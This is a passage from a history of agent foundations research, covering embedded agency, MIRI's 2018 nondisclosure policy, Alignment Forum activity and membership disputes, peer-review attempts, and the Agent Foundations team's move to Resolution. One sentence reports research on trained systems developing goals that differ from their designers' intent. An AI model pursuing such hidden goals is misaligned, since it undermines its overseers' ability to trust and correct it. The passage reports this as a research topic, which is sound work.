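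| Subsystem alignment | The agent consists of parts, which may work against each other | Little; this was mostly new |

The paper version, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), admitted that nobody could define optimization for an agent inside the world "without making major type errors". A chess program optimizes a function, because it can put in any legal move and calculate the position that follows. An agent inside the world has no function into which it can put alternative actions, because the world contains only the action it actually takes.

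Their open problems include logical uncertainty, even though *Logical Induction* had appeared two years earlier, and logical updatelessness, which Garrabrant had described on the old forum in 2017. Another is multi-level modelling. An agent may need to think of a table both as furniture and as a collection of atoms, and to move between the two descriptions while recognising that they refer to the same table.

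Garrabrant had been using similar categories since the spring. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) originally called one of them "naturalized world-models", which MIRI renamed "embedded world-models" that November. Its examples include the problem of identifying diamond after a change of physics, which was already in the 2014 agenda.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on subsystem alignment by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, concerns trained systems that develop goals different from the ones their designers trained them for. MIRI's 2018 fundraising post had announced it under the title "The Inner Alignment Problem".

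### MIRI's decision to keep research private

On 22 November 2018, 24 days after the Alignment Forum launched, Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release was likely to improve safety in some specific way.

The secrecy applied mainly to a programme that MIRI had announced in 2017. Its researchers wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions about reasoning systems. They hoped to find a method as widely useful as gradient descent, which trains neural networks, but much easier to understand and direct. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Fallenstein, who had founded the forum, began a forerunner of the programme about three years earlier and stopped posting on the forum in 2015,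 perhaps partly for that reason.

Soares called the aim of all this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was logical induction, a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. Machine-learning researchers had no use for it, but a few years earlier nobody could have written down any such theory.

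He thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and did them little good. Fallenstein had opened the forum on the opposite assumption, that researchers should share unfinished results quickly.

Soares also worried that a better understanding of optimization might help people build more capable AI. He thought MIRI should publish its insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds. For example, if a number is between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root is between about 1.97 and 2.02. Using bounds makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. He thought publishing might do harm if the insights were more like probability theory, which cannot itself recognise a cat in a picture but was central to the discovery of methods that can. It could take five or ten years to find out which kind they were. Researchers who kept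 this in mind avoided whole lines of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit people, get outside criticism and show donors that the work was worth supporting. The old forum's own subject was also affected. Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the self-trust problem. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but it does not seem to have appeared.

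Embedded agency remained a major focus at MIRI, and most of that research stayed public, so Garrabrant and Demski continued to post on the Alignment Forum. But readers could no longer tell how much of MIRI's thinking they were seeing.

### How much people posted

Before the launch, 34 invited researchers had forecast that they would together write 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day. The developers promised, with a winking face, to report a year later on how accurate everyone had been. No such report seems to have followed, but the totals in *Welcome & FAQ!* allow a rough check. About 1,020 days passed between the launch and August 2021:

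| | Forecast per day | Actual total | Actual per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 0.99 | about 2,000 | about 2.0 |
| Comments | 3.2 | about 9,000 | about 8.8 |

The site was therefore two to three times as active as forecast. Several hundred people contributed, so this doesn't show that the 34 wrote as much as they had expected to. If they had written exactly that much, they would have produced about half of the posts and a little over a third of the comments.

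The total for posts may also be too high. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and found that output had grown to "over 400" articles a year, whereas two posts a day would be more than 700. The developers' total may have included posts imported from the old forum, or the collection may have been incomplete. Even 400 a year, or 1.1 a day, is above the forecast.

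According to the developers, posts averaged 4.5 comments each. Fallenstein's last ten posts on the old forum averaged about two. The comparison is loose, but it fits Habryka's argument that a research forum needed LessWrong's readers.

### The share of agent foundations

Kirchner and colleagues also sorted the articles by subject. They used a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for articles on similar subjects. An algorithm then used these lists to divide the articles into five groups, which the researchers named afterwards. The largest was "alignment foundations", with 988 of 3,201 articles (31%). The others were value alignment (670), tool alignment (593), agent alignment (567) and AI governance (383).

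These figures combine the Alignment Forum with research papers published elsewhere. Foundations work mostly appeared on the Alignment Forum, so its share there must have been above 31%. It was at most 46%, the share if all 988 articles were among the site's 2,138 posts. The true share of agent foundations was probably lower than this range suggests, because the 988 articles include conceptual work that the old forum might have rejected as non-technical.

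Almost everything on the old forum was about agent foundations, but by 2022 the subject's share had fallen to between a third and a half. Kirchner and colleagues also found that foundations research came first and other subjects developed later. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since, but the share has probably fallen further because research on trained systems has grown so much.

Five people wrote much of the foundations work. Armstrong had 154 articles in the group, Garrabrant 95, Demski 94, John Wentworth 57 and a user called Diffractor 44. Their counts add up to 45% of the total, but their actual share is somewhat lower because some articles have two of these authors. The top three had all been regular writers on the old forum.

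### Membership and complaints from outsiders

An independent board, with representatives of the main research organisations, oversees major decisions about the Alignment Forum. Even very good professional work on alignment does not guarantee membership. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the moderators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about a person's work.

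The interpretability researcher who complained about this in 2021 asked Habryka whether their record was good enough. Habryka replied that the moderators had discussed it and decided it was not, though the review was "great". He added that the moderators might have a blind spot. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science journals, so the moderators didn't see much of their work, whereas agent foundations researchers had few other outlets. Agent foundations, the old forum's subject, therefore had an advantage in membership decisions, at least for a time.

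*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* also suggested dividing the site into two channels, one for members and one for newcomers, so that members could find good outside work without visiting LessWrong. Habryka said the team was too small to run a separate site and estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff. The review queue that opened that August may still have been manageable, because only people who used it could expect an answer.

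Other outsiders had similar trouble. *Issue with AI alignment*, a post on the EA Forum, describes one case. Its writer contacted a moderator through the site's chat window, and they talked until the moderator stopped replying. The writer then emailed the team, got no answer, and commented in a public thread. The post calls this gatekeeping and says it reduces the diversity of opinion in the field. This is weaker evidence than the researcher's complaint, because a moderator might have had good reasons to reject the work, but both accounts describe messages that went unanswered.

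### Attempts at peer review

Votes and comments do not guarantee that anyone has checked a post carefully. In February 2021, Adam Shimi asked readers to nominate posts for detailed reviews (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*). Shimi planned to write the reviews with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, to learn what a good review in this field would look like and eventually draft guidelines. LessWrong's team supported the project but did not run it.

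Most people who replied nominated their own posts. Wentworth explained that much of the writing on the site is exploratory and readers should tolerate gaps in it, but sometimes an author is confident of an idea and wants people to try hard to refute it. Another reader worried that public reviews, unlike academic reviews, which are usually private, would distress some authors and discourage them from writing. Shimi agreed that the reviewers should at least warn authors first.

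The first of the *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (Shimi, Collman and Perret) covered a post about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. This was a forecasting question, very different from the theorems on the old forum.

A later proposal, *Review AI Alignment posts*, came from LessWrong's team. It invited alignment researchers to take part, as an experiment, in LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess older posts. Its author had hesitated to create anything more official because the field had no shared standards of quality.

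Rohin Shah, whom the post had mentioned as wanting more review, replied that he was not optimistic. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing, when comments on the details would be more useful. He also thought that to fix confused work, reviewers would have to reason better than its authors. Another participant objected that reviewers only had to make different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect them to catch much. He already gave authors private feedback, and thought that making it public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds.

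Another participant in the same discussion wanted a journal that paid for careful reviews, rejected unsuitable papers within a week, and returned first reviews within two weeks. They said existing venues were too slow, with four months considered good, and had few reviewers who understood alignment. Someone replied that several people had suggested journals or conferences before, but none had happened. A member of the site's team, apparently Habryka, admitted to having neglected the Alignment Forum's design "for quite a while".

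Shah's objection seems weaker for agent foundations than for most of the field, because a competent reviewer can settle whether a proof is correct, even if there may be an old disagreement about whether the theorem matters. Fallenstein's comments on the old forum had found such errors in proofs. However, few people can check these proofs, and fewer have the time.

### MIRI closes its Agent Foundations team

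MIRI reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and scaled back its ambitions for alignment research. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the low point in 2022, according to its end-of-year update for 2024. MIRI then turned to the public with a new wave of outreach, which its *April 2024 Newsletter* dates to early 2023, when Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* and gave a TED talk.

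On 14 June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

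In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By 8 August he had been out of work for just over a month and had not found funding. The decision process, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year.

A reader of the newsletter on LessWrong found the decision hard to understand. MIRI wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, and a pause is useful because it gives people time to do something. The reader asked why MIRI would not at least keep sponsoring the team if agent foundations was among the problems people would need to solve in that time. MIRI's announcement did not explain why it had rejected that option. Its pessimism was about the time available, an objection that a successful pause would remove.

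### Conferences, fellowships and papers

By then, the field didn't depend on MIRI. GreaterWrong's list of LessWrong posts labelled *Agent Foundations* includes work from several groups up to February 2026. Kosoy and others continued to develop infra-Bayesianism, and Brittany Gelb wrote a multi-part introduction to it. Cole Wyeth worked on AIXI. Wentworth studied which concepts different minds are likely to share. Alex Altair ran the Dovetail fellowship, which advertised for new fellows in 2024 and 2025 and held a round of talks in early 2026.

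Researchers now often publish a formal paper and announce it in a forum post. Kosoy did this in 2024 with work on bandit problems (repeated choices between uncertain rewards), and Wyeth did it in December 2025 with a paper on AIXI. Carnegie Mellon University hosted a conference on agent foundations in 2025, and that December the organisers announced another for 2026. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, produced a volume of proceedings, which its organisers discussed in an April 2025 post. The proceedings are the closest thing to the journal that people had proposed.

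As on the old forum, arguments about the field attract more replies than its mathematics. Altair's essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* had 29 comments when GreaterWrong compiled its list, and Wyeth's *"We are confused about agency"* had 37. Wyeth's technical post on embedded agents and Gelb's on decision processes had none, although readers gave each about 40 points.

### The team's new home at Resolution

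In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the theory of neural networks, founded an alignment research organisation called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). The organisation, which later changed its name to Resolution, planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders thought AI companies relied too heavily on experiments, which cannot give them strong reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before they train it.

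The former MIRI team moved to Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists its members as himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Their projects include building on Condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, continuing the work on trust that Demski published in 2025, and looking for better foundations for game theory. Gillen recommends *Embedded Agency* as the best explanation of why they study these topics, and names reflective oracles, UDT, logical induction and corrigibility among the results they want to build on.

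The money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and had commissioned the sceptical reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving was the only funder at the start and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The full amount would have covered MIRI's spending at its 2019–2023 level for at least 20 years. But agent foundations is only one of Resolution's subjects, and neither organisation has published the team's share.

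Gillen shares some of MIRI's pessimism. He thinks this research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and much the same belief led Soares and Yudkowsky to close the team. He generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence, but still sees value in adding to what people will need to know.

Resolution also wants AI systems to do much of the research. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, mentions the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Its founders argue that theory makes automation safer because proofs filter out false progress better than experiments do. They also point out that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. This is a particular problem for agent foundations, where a computer can check that a proof follows from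 a definition of corrigibility but not that the definition describes what people want.

Gillen is unsure how much AI will help his team. Before joining, he worried that efforts to automate alignment research might also make AI more capable, a concern that was one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy in 2018. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid such work. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly unless a review finds that a result could be misused, which is nearly the reverse of MIRI's policy.

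Some of that output will presumably reach the Alignment Forum, whose 2021 guide has no rule about posts or proofs produced by AI. New accounts do face checks. Resolution's founders normally list authors alphabetically but put Geoffrey Irving first on their launch post because an author with a less established account would have gone through "a lengthy screen".
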